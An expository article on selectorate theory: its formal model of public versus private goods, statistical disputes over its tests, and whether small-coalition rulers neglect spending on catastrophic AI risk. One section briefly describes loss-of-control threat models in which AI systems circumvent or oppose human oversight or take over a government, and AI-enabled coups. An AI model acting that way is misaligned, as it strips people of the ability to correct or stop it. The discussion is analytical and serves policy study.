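# Selectorate theory and whether rulers with small coalitions underinvest in reducing catastrophic AI risk

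## What is selectorate theory, and what does it have to do with AI risk?

Selectorate theory is a political science theory that explains government policies by the number of people whose support a ruler needs to stay in office. A ruler who needs a few hundred generals and officials can reward each of them richly, but one who needs twenty million voters has to win them with things everybody enjoys, such as safe streets or a growing economy. On this theory, rulers who need few supporters spend on favours and neglect whatever benefits the population at large. Lowering the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe seems to benefit the population at large, so such rulers might neglect that too.

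Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed selectorate theory in a series of articles and set it out in full in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They wanted to explain why leaders who bring peace and prosperity often lose office, while leaders who preside over corruption, war and misery keep it. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) reports that nearly half of democratic leaders left office within about a year of taking power, compared with about a third of autocrats, and that a quarter of autocrats but almost no democrats lasted more than eight years. Economists had usually blamed bad policy on ignorance or ideology. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors assumed instead that leaders want above all to hold office, since they can do nothing else without it. They asked which policies keep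 leaders there and concluded that, for some, corruption does.

### Who keeps a ruler in office

The *selectorate* (S) is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler, and the ruler draws his supporters from it. When Richard I of England died in April 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope, who had three candidates to choose from. Under universal suffrage, the selectorate is the whole electorate.

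The *winning coalition* (W) is the smallest set of selectorate members whose support keeps the ruler in office. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had universal suffrage, but he ruled because the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen backed him. Bill Clinton won about 43 percent of the vote in 1992, but his winning coalition, strictly counted, was a little over 38 percent, because he needed only to beat George Bush's 38 percent.

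When W is small relative to S, supporters tend to stay loyal to the ruler. This tendency is called the *loyalty norm*. A challenger may have promised a place to an official who helps overthrow the ruler, but once in power the challenger can pick supporters from the whole selectorate. In the formal model, the official's chance of a place is W/S. If a ruler needs 1,000 supporters and could draw them from ten million people, that chance is one in ten thousand, so the official does better to stay loyal. In the Soviet Union, for example, almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence, so the leadership always had a substitute ready for a disloyal member of the elite.

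| | Selectorate (S) | Winning coalition (W) | W/S | Supporters' loyalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military junta | Small: senior officers | Small: a critical group of generals and colonels | Fairly high | Weak |
| One-party state | Large: party members, or nearly every citizen | Small: the top of the party | Very low | Strong |
| Electoral democracy | Large: adult citizens | Large: a majority or plurality of voters | Up to about a half | Weak |

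A junta leader and a party boss both depend on a few supporters and reward them with favours, but the party boss is more secure. A colonel who changes sides has fair odds of serving the next general, so the junta leader must keep rewarding him well. The party boss's supporters have worse odds under a successor, so he can give them less and keep the difference. He may steal it, but Bueno de Mesquita (2007) points out in *Leopold II and the Selectorate* that he may also save it for fending off threats to his rule or spend it on a pet project, and some rulers' pet projects benefit their people.

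### What rulers pay with

*Private goods* are rewards that only coalition members receive, such as money, offices and impunity. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) takes an example from Robert Bates's work on farming in Africa. Many governments there set up marketing boards that bought all crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price. A higher price would have helped every farmer, but these governments instead kept farmers producing by offering cheap loans, fertiliser and seed to those they chose.

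A *public good* can't be withheld from anyone, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. The eradication of smallpox is one, because it protects everyone, including people whose governments did nothing towards the campaign. Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, worry rulers because they help citizens organise against them. These are called *coordination goods*. Public health, schooling and roads are *general public goods*, which help an opposition much less. In Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), a transcript of a talk at Harvard, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that freedom of assembly shrinks the longer a leader has held office and grows with the size of the coalition.

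*Club goods* fall between private and public goods. Many people can share them without using them up, but the owner can exclude outsiders. One example is the bunker that the US government built during the Cold War under the Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia, to shelter Congress from a nuclear attack. Hundreds of legislators could have used it together, but the public would have been kept out.

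Real policies usually mix these types. National defence protects everyone and also enriches contractors. How much it enriches them depends on whether the government invites public bids or gives the work to a friend.

The theory's inventors often illustrate this with Leopold II, who was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium he depended on an elected government, and he backed a large programme of public works and an 1889 law to protect women and children. In the Congo he depended on the Force Publique, an armed body of fewer than 20,000 mostly African employees and 400 European officers. He built roads only where they moved rubber to market, and his agents beat, maimed and often killed people who missed their quotas. As many as ten million people may have died. Bueno de Mesquita calls this a nearly perfect natural experiment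 because the ruler's character was the same in both places. Racism is an obvious alternative explanation, but he responds that Mobutu Sese Seko shared his subjects' race, relied on a similarly small coalition and looted the same country. That response is somewhat persuasive, but Belgium and the Congo differed in many ways besides coalition size, and the theory's inventors chose the example themselves.

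### Why W is not another word for democracy

Coalition size and democracy are different measures, so "small-coalition ruler" does not always mean "dictator". In the 2001 article, scores on the two measures have a correlation of 0.9995 among the most autocratic and most democratic countries, but only 0.63 among the many countries in between. Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew scored 0.75 out of 1 on coalition size and 0.40 on democracy. India had the same coalition score but usually scored between 0.90 and 0.95 on democracy. Indian elections were free, but in many constituencies a local patron could deliver a block of votes, and a politician who satisfied the patron could ignore the voters.

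People usually count an independent judiciary, a free press and civil liberties as parts of democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues leave them out of W because they want to explain them. Their theory predicts that leaders who need many supporters will supply these things, and nobody could test that prediction if W included them by definition.

W varies among democracies. A directly elected president may need the support of about half the voters. In a two-party parliament with single-member seats, half the votes in half the seats are enough, or a quarter of the total. Bueno de Mesquita puts W lower still in many proportional systems. A commenter on *Building Blocks of Politics*, an overview of the theory on the forum LessWrong, objects that Israel's proportional system requires close to a true majority, while a British government can win a large parliamentary majority with 35 percent of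 the vote. More fundamentally, Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, reject the statistics behind the claim that W accounts for most of democracy's effects, and *Power Tool or Dull Blade* questions how useful the concepts of S and W are in autocracies that lack working rules of succession. A small-coalition ruler is one whose W is small, whatever the regime is called.

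### Catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, social collapse or a permanent loss of human control. The most debated route is *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against human direction and nobody can stop or correct them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, find that opinion is sharply split. Some researchers consider even human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws on earlier work to separate active cases, in which the AI circumvents or opposes human oversight, from passive ones, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the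 system or because their competitors are doing the same. Governments and firms that are worried about rivals could therefore give up control even if no AI opposes them.

Another route is misuse. Someone might use AI to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Large accidents are also a risk. A few models underlie services in healthcare, finance and other sectors, as Bengio and colleagues note, so one fault can cause failures in many places at once.

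Reducing these risks costs a government money, time and freedom of action:

- Testing takes skilled staff, computing power and protected facilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists system evaluations, loss-of-control assessment and secure infrastructure for evaluations as separate fields of work.
- Regulation takes officials who understand the technology. A major law needs years to draft and pass, and the best systems improve from month to month.
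- Security means guarding models and data centres against thieves and foreign spies, every day and at the state's or the company's expense.
- Delayed deployment means giving up, for a while, whatever the system would have earned or done. If a government keeps AI out of the power grid, it also forgoes a better-run grid.
- Restraint agreed with rivals limits a country's sovereignty and takes long negotiation. A government that doubts the other side's good faith will fear that it is slowing down alone.

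All of these costs come immediately, but the benefit is avoiding a catastrophe that might happen years later or under another ruler.

Few governments face the choice at full scale. The United States produced 64.5 percent of the notable AI models of 2024 and China 24.2 percent, according to a count that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. For now, China is the main country with a small-coalition government that builds advanced AI. AI use is more widespread. More than half the people in the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, already use AI, and rulers whose countries build no models still decide which AI systems their armies, police and power stations may run.

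### Two answers

On one view, safety is a public good, so rulers with small coalitions will neglect it. A testing laboratory or a six-month delay protects every citizen and foreigner, so it gives a general or a party secretary no particular reason to stay loyal, whereas a data-centre contract for his brother-in-law does. A ruler who spends on the laboratory what a challenger would spend on the contract risks losing power, and under the theory he has no reason to take that risk.

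On the opposing view, safety is a *survival good*, which a ruler funds because his own tenure or life depends on it. A dictator can avoid bad hospitals by flying abroad, but he can't so easily escape an engineered pandemic or an AI system that has taken over his government. He may expect to rule for decades, so he has a great deal to lose, and he has revenue he can spend as he likes. In protecting himself, he would also protect the population. Selectorate theory allows for this. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argued in the Harvard talk that a leader who foresees a mass uprising will sometimes supply more public goods to stay in power.

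So the dispute is largely about how much of the danger would reach the ruler, whether he believes it is real, and whether he could buy protection for only himself and his circle.

Few studies directly examine how the size of a ruler's coalition affects spending on AI safety. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how an AI system's goals might weigh against human power to override it, describes selectorate theory as the closest formal analogue to its own problem and explains where the two differ. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is closer to politics. It warns that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with loyal machines and so need fewer human supporters, but it covers seizing power, not spending on safety. No government has yet experienced an AI catastrophe, so no data set records which kinds of ruler prevent one. Most of the evidence has to come by analogy from older dangers,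 such as chemical plants, reactors and air pollution, which rulers with large and small coalitions have both had to manage.

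## Why would a small coalition lead a ruler to neglect public goods?

According to selectorate theory, small-coalition rulers neglect public goods because favours are a cheaper way to keep their supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of a ruler with $1,000, who could spend it all on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If he needs only ten supporters, he can instead give each of them $100, and they will prefer the cash. If he needs more than fifty, each supporter's share falls below $20, and they will prefer the public good. The rest of the population has no influence on the choice, so a ruler with ten supporters would hand out the cash even in a country of a million people, where the public good would be worth $20 million in total.

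Rulers can provide a mix of public and private goods and keep some of the money for themselves, but rivals bid for the same supporters. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these factors interact. It assumes one pattern of tastes, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues prove their results for a wide class of them.

### Favours or public goods

Suppose a ruler has W supporters and spends a total of M on them. He buys x units of a public good at a price of p each, and he gives every supporter z units of private goods, which cost 1 each. His spending adds up to

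px + Wz = M

The ruler pays for the public good once, however many supporters he has, but he pays for private goods separately for each of his W supporters. Each supporter's satisfaction is √x + √z, where x is the amount of the public good and z is the amount of private goods she receives. Because of the square roots, she values each extra unit of a good less than the one before, so she likes to have some of both.

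To please his supporters as much as M allows, the ruler divides the money so that one more dollar would do equally well either way. A dollar buys 1/p units of the public good, which raises each supporter's satisfaction by 1/(2p√x). Divided among W people as private goods, it raises each one's satisfaction by 1/(2W√z). These are equal when √z = (p/W)√x. Putting that into the budget gives

public share of spending = px/M = W/(W + p)

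If the public good costs 100 a unit, a ruler with ten supporters spends 10/110 of the money on it, or about 9 percent, while a ruler with 5,000 supporters spends 98 percent. The ruler splits the money evenly when the coalition size, W, equals the price of the public good, p, so a more expensive public good needs a larger coalition to receive the same share.

*The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger 2024) uses a later version of the model in which public goods raise tax revenue. The added revenue covers part of the cost of a road, so even a ruler with a small coalition has a reason to build some roads. A laboratory that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would probably raise very little revenue, so the ruler would have to pay nearly all of its cost.

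### How much a rival forces the ruler to spend

The ruler wants to keep as much of his revenue, R, as possible, but a challenger limits how much he can keep. The challenger tries to win over one of the ruler's supporters by offering to spend all of R at once, on the best mix of public and private goods for a coalition of the same size. If she accepts, the ruler falls and she benefits from that spending.

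After that her prospects are worse. The new ruler also wants to keep money for himself, so from the next period on he spends only M. Her chance of a lasting place in his coalition is only W/S. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive this from the assumptions that rulers favour people they get on with, and that nobody knows who those people are until a challenger is in office. If she misses out, she still enjoys the public good but gets no private goods. Her satisfaction falls from √x + √z to √x, a loss of the fraction p/(W + p). That is a loss of 91 percent with ten supporters and 2 percent with 5,000.

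She also cares less about later benefits than present ones. The *discount factor*, δ, is the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period, and is between 0 and 1. If the weights for all periods add up to 1, the present period has weight 1 − δ and all later periods together have weight δ.

The ruler survives if staying with him is at least as good for her as defecting. In this illustration a supporter's satisfaction is proportional to the square root of total spending, so the least he can spend satisfies

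√M = (1 − δ)√R + δ√M × [1 − (1 − W/S) × p/(W + p)]

The left side is what she gets by staying. On the right is the windfall, followed by later satisfaction minus what she can expect to lose through exclusion. Collecting the terms in √M gives

√(M/R) = (1 − δ) / [(1 − δ) + δ × p/(W + p) × (1 − W/S)]

The numerator, 1 − δ, is the weight she puts on the challenger's windfall. The denominator adds her expected loss from defecting to that same weight. The loss has three parts: δ is the weight she puts on the future, p/(W + p) is the fraction of her satisfaction that she would lose if the new ruler dropped her, and 1 − W/S is the chance that he will. If her expected loss were zero, the ruler would have to spend everything to match the challenger, but he has to spend less as her expected loss grows.

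Suppose a public good costs 100 a unit, the selectorate has 10,000 members and the discount factor is 0.5. For a ruler with ten supporters, √(M/R) is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.909 × 0.999), or 0.524. Squaring that gives 0.275, so he spends about 27 percent of revenue and keeps the rest.

| Winning coalition (W) | Revenue spent | Spent on the public good | Spent on private goods | Kept by the ruler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
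| 10 | 27.5% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 72.5% |
| 100 | 44.7% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 55.3% |
| 1,000 | 85.4% | 77.7% | 7.8% | 14.6% |
| 5,000 | 98.1% | 96.1% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The ruler with 5,000 supporters spends about 38 times as much on the public good as the ruler with ten. This is mostly because the public good's share of spending is about eleven times as large, while total spending is only about three and a half times as large.

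The size of the selectorate affects how much a ruler spends, but not how he divides it between the public good and private rewards. If ten supporters come from a selectorate of only 20, as in a junta, each has an even chance of a place under the next ruler. The junta leader then has to spend 47 percent of revenue, but most of the extra money goes to his supporters and only 4.3 percent of revenue goes to the public good.

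A ruler can spend less to keep patient supporters. If the discount factor is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the ruler with ten supporters out of 10,000 can stay in office by spending 1.2 percent of revenue, because his supporters care more about keeping their places. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that "patience is not a virtue". In the model, far-sightedness mostly makes supporters afraid to leave the ruler, so it may not lead them to press for protection against distant catastrophes. But the model's public good provides its benefits immediately, and patient people would presumably put a higher value than impatient people on one whose benefits arrive in twenty years.

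This argument assumes that the ruler's current supporters are sure of their places. Zeilberger doubts this because Stalin, Mao and Saddam Hussein all purged their inner circles. If supporters are as unsure of the ruler as they are of the challenger, they have no reason to prefer him, and he has to spend all his revenue to keep them. In the illustration, the ruler with ten supporters would then spend 9 percent of revenue on the public good instead of 2.5 percent. The other 91 percent would still go to his supporters. So insecurity among supporters can raise spending on public goods somewhat, but a ruler with a small coalition still spends mostly on favours. Zeilberger adds that insiders may have a reason to permit purges, because their insecurity forces the ruler to spend more on them.

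Insiders have little reason to want a larger coalition when theirs is very small. With revenue of a million, each supporter's satisfaction is about 174 in a coalition of ten, but only about 95 in a coalition of a hundred. Once there are several hundred supporters, further growth begins to help them, because it weakens loyalty and the ruler has to try harder to keep their support. At 5,000 supporters, each one's satisfaction is back up to 100. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use this pattern to explain why a king and a small court agree on keeping the court small, while a larger court may push for wider membership against the king's wishes. Outsiders get only the public good, so they gain from any growth in the coalition up to about half the selectorate.

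The result reverses when a challenger needs the support of more than half the people. If he needs 7,500 out of 10,000, the ruler can block him by keeping the support of 2,501, so the ruler looks after those people. A rule that requires very broad consent can therefore make a ruler depend on fewer people than simple majority rule would.

Some public goods, such as a secure testing centre, are either provided whole or not at all. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, models this case with a public good that costs p and is worth 1 to every citizen. The country gains if its population is larger than p. But each of the ruler's W supporters gives up p/W in private goods to gain 1, so the ruler provides the good only if W is larger than p. A challenger can offer each of the S members of the selectorate only a small chance of private goods, so he does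 best to promise the public good whenever S is larger than p. If the good costs 100 and the selectorate numbers 10,000, a challenger will campaign on it, but a ruler with ten supporters will beat him by giving them money instead.

### Does a public good buy loyalty?

The theory also holds that rulers with large coalitions supply plenty of public goods, but Arena and Nicoletti (2014) argue in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision* that this conclusion depends on "a few peculiar modeling choices". A supporter enjoys a public good whether or not she backs the ruler, and when he has thousands of supporters, her choice hardly affects his survival. The public good therefore gives her little reason to be loyal.

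The illustration has this problem. Suppose the ruler will survive whatever one supporter does. She gets √x + √z if she stays with him and √x if she deserts him. She gets the public good either way, so it doesn't affect her decision. Yet the ruler with 5,000 supporters spends 96 percent of revenue on the public good and less than 2 percent on the private goods that she would lose by deserting. He would do better with club goods, which his supporters can share and his opponents can't use. Arena and Nicoletti therefore still emphasize coalition size, but they expect leaders with large coalitions to provide more club goods, and not necessarily more public goods.

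The original model avoids the difficulty by making every supporter decisive. The ruler has exactly W supporters, so he falls if one of them leaves for a challenger who can assemble a coalition of his own. That supporter is then choosing between two rulers' public goods, so √x stays in her decision. This fits a general who depends on five colonels, any of whom could bring him down, but not a party with twenty million voters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that under slightly different rules a ruler would recruit more supporters than he needs, in which case no single supporter would be decisive. The theory depends on the assumption for large coalitions, where it is least plausible. It is more plausible for small ones, but public goods matter little there anyway.

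The theory's inventors could reply that a secret ballot changes the comparison. Persico (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Democratic Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, points out that politicians can't punish an individual for an anonymous vote. A voter can therefore secretly vote against the government without losing her private goods. Her vote can only affect who wins, so if she votes, she may as well choose the party whose whole programme, including public goods, is better for her. This seems to me the best defence of the original result, though it doesn't explain why she would vote at all. By one estimate, the average American had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, so a policy would have to be worth $60 million to a voter to justify spending one dollar to vote for it.

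Two of the theory's inventors, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, argue that a vote can matter even when it can't change who wins. In *Contingent Prize Allocation and Pivotal Voting* (2011), parties reward groups of voters according to how strongly each group supports them. *Prizes, Groups and Pivotal Voting in a Poisson Voting Game* (Smith, LaGatta and Bueno de Mesquita, 2012) gives the example of three villages of equal size, where the winning party will build a hospital in the village that gives it the most votes. If everyone votes for the same party, each village has a one-in-three chance of getting the hospital. If one villager stays at home, her village gives the party one vote fewer than the others do, and its chance drops to zero, even though the same party still wins.

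A voter's influence over the prize falls surprisingly slowly as the electorate grows. When nobody knows exactly how many people will vote, it is inversely proportional to the square root of her group's size, so a voter in a group a hundred times as large has a tenth of the influence. Her influence over who wins falls exponentially unless the parties are perfectly balanced. Smith and colleagues use this difference to explain how a party can keep winning free elections even when voters widely regard it as the worse one. They also find the practice in established democracies. For example, the Democratic Party of Cook County, which includes Chicago, gave ward representatives votes on its committees in proportion to the Democratic votes their wards had delivered.

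But a hospital in one village is close to a club good, because people in the other two villages may live too far away to use it. This work explains how a ruler with a very large coalition can win loyalty with shared goods, but because it relies on goods like this, it largely concedes Arena and Nicoletti's point. Smith, Bueno de Mesquita and LaGatta (2017) also allow parties to punish groups, which takes their model even further from goods that nobody can lose.

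Public goods can sometimes win loyalty even when no single supporter matters. In an earlier version of his paper, Persico (2021) assumes that no citizen can affect the ruler's survival alone, but that the winner of a struggle for power takes something, such as a job or a home, from whoever backed the loser. People then support the side they expect to win. The ruler can't stop an opponent from breathing clean air, but he can leave her much less able to enjoy it, so the benefit she gets from even a public good depends partly on whether she supports him. Persico finds that repressive rulers can provide basic health care and schooling if a broad section of the population can remove them by acting together.

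The 2023 version adds that rulers neglect people who can't coordinate. In Russia before 1914, peasants were the great majority but lived scattered across the country, while factory workers lived and worked close together. The tsarist state gave the workers some protection and was fairly open that it did so to prevent unrest. An employer who illegally cut wages faced a fine of 100 rubles, but if the cut led to labour unrest, he could go to prison for up to three months. Persico offers the case as an illustration, not a test of the model, but it suggests that the number of people who could bring a ruler down may matter as much as the number whose support he currently needs.

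Arena and Nicoletti's objection does no damage to the prediction about small coalitions. A ruler with ten supporters prefers private goods whether or not each of the ten is decisive. The contrast with large coalitions is what weakens. Suppose that the shared good in the illustration is a club good, with the same price, and that the ruler can shut out everyone outside his coalition. He divides his spending as before, but a supporter who loses her place now loses everything. The fraction p/(W + p) becomes 1, and the formula shrinks to

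√(M/R) = (1 − δ) / [(1 − δ) + δ × (1 − W/S)]

The ruler with 5,000 supporters now spends only 44 percent of revenue and keeps 56 percent, up from 2 percent. The ruler with ten supporters spends 25 percent, slightly less than before. Outsiders get nothing from either ruler. This calculation still assumes that every supporter is decisive and that the ruler can exclude all outsiders, which is rarely possible when the coalition includes half the country. Even so, a larger coalition does much less to ensure good policy if the ruler can limit the benefits to his supporters.

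For AI safety, much then depends on whether a government can limit the benefits to its supporters. It could protect hospitals and power stations in loyal districts against AI-assisted attacks and leave the others exposed, but a test that keeps a dangerous system from being released protects every district. If Arena and Nicoletti are right, a president who needs forty million votes may have little more electoral reason to pay for that test than a dictator who needs ten generals.

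## Does the prediction hold up in cross-country data?

Countries with large winning coalitions tend to have better schools, higher life expectancy and less corruption than countries with small ones. They also tend to be richer and more democratic, and political scientists have argued since 2003 about how much of the difference coalition size explains.

### How the 2003 book scored W and S

Nobody can count the winning coalition of every country in every year. In *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead estimated W from features of government that existing databases already covered. Wong (2017), in *Selectorate Theory in Hybrid Regimes*, sets out the scoring. A government earns a quarter of a point for each of four features:

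- Civilians run it.
- There is some competition for the top office.
- Regular elections give outsiders some chance of reaching that office.
- Parties compete, and power regularly changes hands.

W therefore has five possible values, from 0 to 1. S has three, depending on whether a country has an elected legislature, an unelected one or none. The book calls these measures "crude and primitive" but good enough to reveal broad tendencies.

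They compared the scores with more than thirty kinds of public and private goods, and nearly all the results matched the theory's predictions. Countries with larger coalitions spent more on schools and health care, vaccinated more children, and had cleaner water and faster growth. Going from the smallest coalition to the largest was associated with a 20 to 40 percent fall in illiteracy and nearly 13.5 extra years of life expectancy.

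Those effects are very large, but democracy might explain them just as well. Most people would call at least three of the four features democratic, and W has a correlation of about 0.8 with the usual democracy score. So the researchers had to show that W still predicts public goods among equally democratic countries. They reported that it does, and that it predicts them better than democracy does when both are in the same analysis.

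### What went wrong in the statistics

Clarke and Stone reran these analyses and found that the authors had not really controlled for democracy.

A study of children's reading could make the same error. Older children have bigger feet and read better, so shoe size predicts reading ability. A researcher who wants to know whether foot size itself matters should compare children of the same age, and she will find that it doesn't. Suppose she instead uses shoe size to guess each child's age, and records only the child's real age minus the guess. A nine-year-old with the feet of a typical eight-year-old scores plus one. She then tries to control for age by comparing children with the same score. But a five-year-old and a ten-year-old whose feet are normal for their ages both score zero, so she is still comparing children of different ages and will attribute to shoe size a difference in reading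 that comes from age.

To control for democracy, *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) first used the sizes of the winning coalition (W) and the selectorate (S) to predict how democratic each country was. It then put the prediction errors, called *residuals*, into the analysis in place of democracy itself. Clarke and Stone prove that this gives W exactly the same estimated effect as leaving democracy out, and they demonstrate it with the book's data on public spending. Without a control for democracy, governments with the largest coalitions spend an estimated 7.76 percent of GDP more than those with the smallest. Adding the residuals leaves the estimate at 7.76.

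The book's fuller analysis of public spending also controlled for S, population and national income, with income again entered as residuals. It found that governments with the largest coalitions spend 2.32 percent of GDP more than those with the smallest, but when Clarke and Stone include democracy and income themselves, governments with the largest coalitions spend 4.47 percent of GDP less. Both estimates are statistically significant, so chance alone would rarely produce results this far from zero.

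Income matters at least as much as democracy in the savings result. The book estimated the effect of W on national savings at 12.64, but this apparent effect was mostly due to large-coalition countries being richer. Countries with the largest coalitions scored 3.69 higher on the book's income scale than those with the smallest, and each point on that scale was associated with 6.24 more savings. Together, these figures mean that leaving out income raised the estimate by about 23 points. Democracy was associated with lower savings, so leaving it out lowered the estimate by about 8 points. Correcting both errors reduces the estimate by about 15 points to −2.58, which is not statistically significant.

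Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 such effects from the book's two main chapters of tests and found that 28 were no longer significant and another five were significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated 64 of the 70. The estimate for life expectancy was more than four times too large, so the 13.5 years should be a little over three at most. The correction most damaged results that the book's authors regarded as their best evidence, including those on government spending, economic growth and political freedoms. But the error had made a few effects look too weak, among them those on investment, trade, the number of doctors and immunity to measles.

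Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors defended their method by telling Clarke and Stone privately that democracy is itself a result of W. If large coalitions make countries freer and richer, then comparing only equally free and equally rich countries hides part of their effect. That is a fair reason to leave democracy out of the analysis and say so, but it can't support the claim that W matters after controlling for democracy. Causation may also run the other way, since a country that grows rich for other reasons may acquire an educated middle class that forces its ruler to seek wider support.

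### The reply and a better measure

The theory's inventors conceded the error but stood by their conclusion. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues ran new tests without residuals on 31 public and private goods. W had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of them. For 25, it explained more of the variation than the aspects of democracy outside the theory.

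The two teams reached such different results partly because they controlled for different things. Clarke and Stone controlled for the full democracy score, which shares some components with W. Countries with the same score differ much less in political competition, which leaves little variation for W to explain. Morrow and colleagues controlled only for the elements of democracy other than W, so their tests attribute the whole effect of political competition to W. These tests are good evidence that something about the way countries choose leaders affects public goods. It might be the number of supporters a leader needs, or it might be voters' power to remove a bad government, which would be an ordinary argument for democracy.

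In *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, Gallagher and Hanson (2013) remained sceptical after the reply because the measures of W and S had not improved. They also cite Hanson's work on W and ethnic diversity, in which he found only weak and inconsistent evidence that W affects public goods in ways that standard measures of political rights and competition miss.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built a new W score from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) data, which draw on the judgements of thousands of country experts. Using standard tests of model fit, they compared the score with eight widely used indicators of regime type on 30 measures of government policy. The new score generally fit the data better. It also did so among democracies alone and among non-democracies alone, which is stronger evidence because the gap between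 democracies and dictatorships can't explain a result within either group. Still, the theory's own inventors designed the score, and a score can fit the data best without measuring what causes the policies.

In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita apply the new score to 165 countries from 1970 to 2019, mainly to learn whether leaders govern worse the longer they stay. In their model, a new leader doesn't know which supporters he likes and trusts. His supporters know that he will drop some of them, so he must reward them well to keep them loyal. For example, two of the 21 ministers in Fidel Castro's first cabinet lost their posts within a year, and four more did the next year. Supporters who survive this sorting grow confident of their places, so the leader can spend less on them and on everyone else. This partly answers Zeilberger's doubt about purges, because the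 model places supporters' insecurity in a ruler's early years.

The analysis compares each country with itself over time, so fixed national traits such as geography can't explain the results. The table gives effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely an outcome varies across all the countries and years. A rise in W from 0.4 to 0.8 takes a country from the 25th percentile to the 70th.

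| Outcome | W rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | Leader goes from year 1 to year 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All rewards combined | +1.0 | −0.13 |
| Equal access to public services | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Private goods relative to public goods | −0.25 | +0.1 |
| Freedom of assembly | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Coalition size has much larger effects than time in office. Its effect on freedom of assembly is about three times its effect on public services, which is unsurprising, since a country can hardly hold competitive elections while banning meetings. The effect on public services is probably the better guide for goods that do not help citizens organise, such as clean water or a safety test.

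Even the smaller number should be read with caution. The public services measure rates whether people get services regardless of their politics, so a government that gave everyone equally little could score well. Melnick and colleagues therefore also tried World Bank figures for spending on health, education and defence. The effects of tenure were in the same direction but were not significant. Those figures are also missing most often for small-coalition governments, which are the most important cases for the theory to explain. V-Dem experts also supply the ratings behind both W and the main outcomes. An expert who thinks well of a government may rate both its elections and its clinics generously, and the two ratings would then rise together even if neither affected the other. The results are similar when a standard democracy index replaces W, which makes them more robust but doesn't separate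 the effect of coalition size from that of democracy.

### Who is in the coalition of an autocrat?

These tests assume that a country's institutions indicate roughly how many supporters its ruler needs. That assumption can fail badly, as it does for Hong Kong and Singapore, which both have a W of 0.75 under the 2003 scoring rules. Singapore had about 2.4 million voters in 2014, so on Wong's count its government needed about 1.2 million of them. Hong Kong's chief executive needed a majority of a 1,200-member Election Committee, or about 600 people.

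Even the figure of 1.2 million is disputable. The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since independence, and Wong concedes that there is a solid case for treating the country as a one-party state. Its leader would then depend on the party's Central Executive Committee, and W would be tiny. Wong prefers to count voters because elections are free of fraud and many Singaporeans accept the party's rule. One could reasonably count the committee instead, and the theory would then make the opposite prediction about Singapore's public services.

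*Power Tool or Dull Blade* generalizes this objection. Where an autocracy has no working rule of succession, observers have to infer the coalition from who seems powerful. That makes the theory hard to refute, because an analyst who sees good public services can always conclude that the coalition was larger than it looked.

Wong avoids some of this trouble by studying a single change that local politics did not cause. Before 1997, a few officials and politicians in London chose Hong Kong's governor, and Wong estimates that W was below ten. When Britain handed the territory to China, Beijing designed a system in which a committee chooses the chief executive.

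Wong puts Hong Kong's W at 600 for the whole period since 1997, although the first committee had only 400 members, so W began at about 200. Either way, W/S stayed at about a half, so supporters' loyalty should not have changed. Singapore, whose system stayed the same, serves as the comparison. If Hong Kong's public spending rose after 1997 and Singapore's did not, the larger coalition is a plausible reason.

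| Percent of GDP spent on | Hong Kong, 1992–96 | Hong Kong, 1997–2001 | Hong Kong, 2007–11 | Singapore, 1992–96 | Singapore, 1997–2001 | Singapore, 2007–11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Social welfare | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Health | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Housing | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

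Hong Kong's spending on education, welfare and health rose immediately after the handover, while Singapore's fell or stayed flat. Wong concludes that public goods increased with W. The later figures support this less strongly. Hong Kong's gain in education spending over Singapore's was 1.2 percent of GDP at first but only 0.2 percent by 2007–11. In housing, Hong Kong's first chief executive launched a large building programme, then dropped it during a recession and under pressure from property developers, who had seats on the Election Committee.

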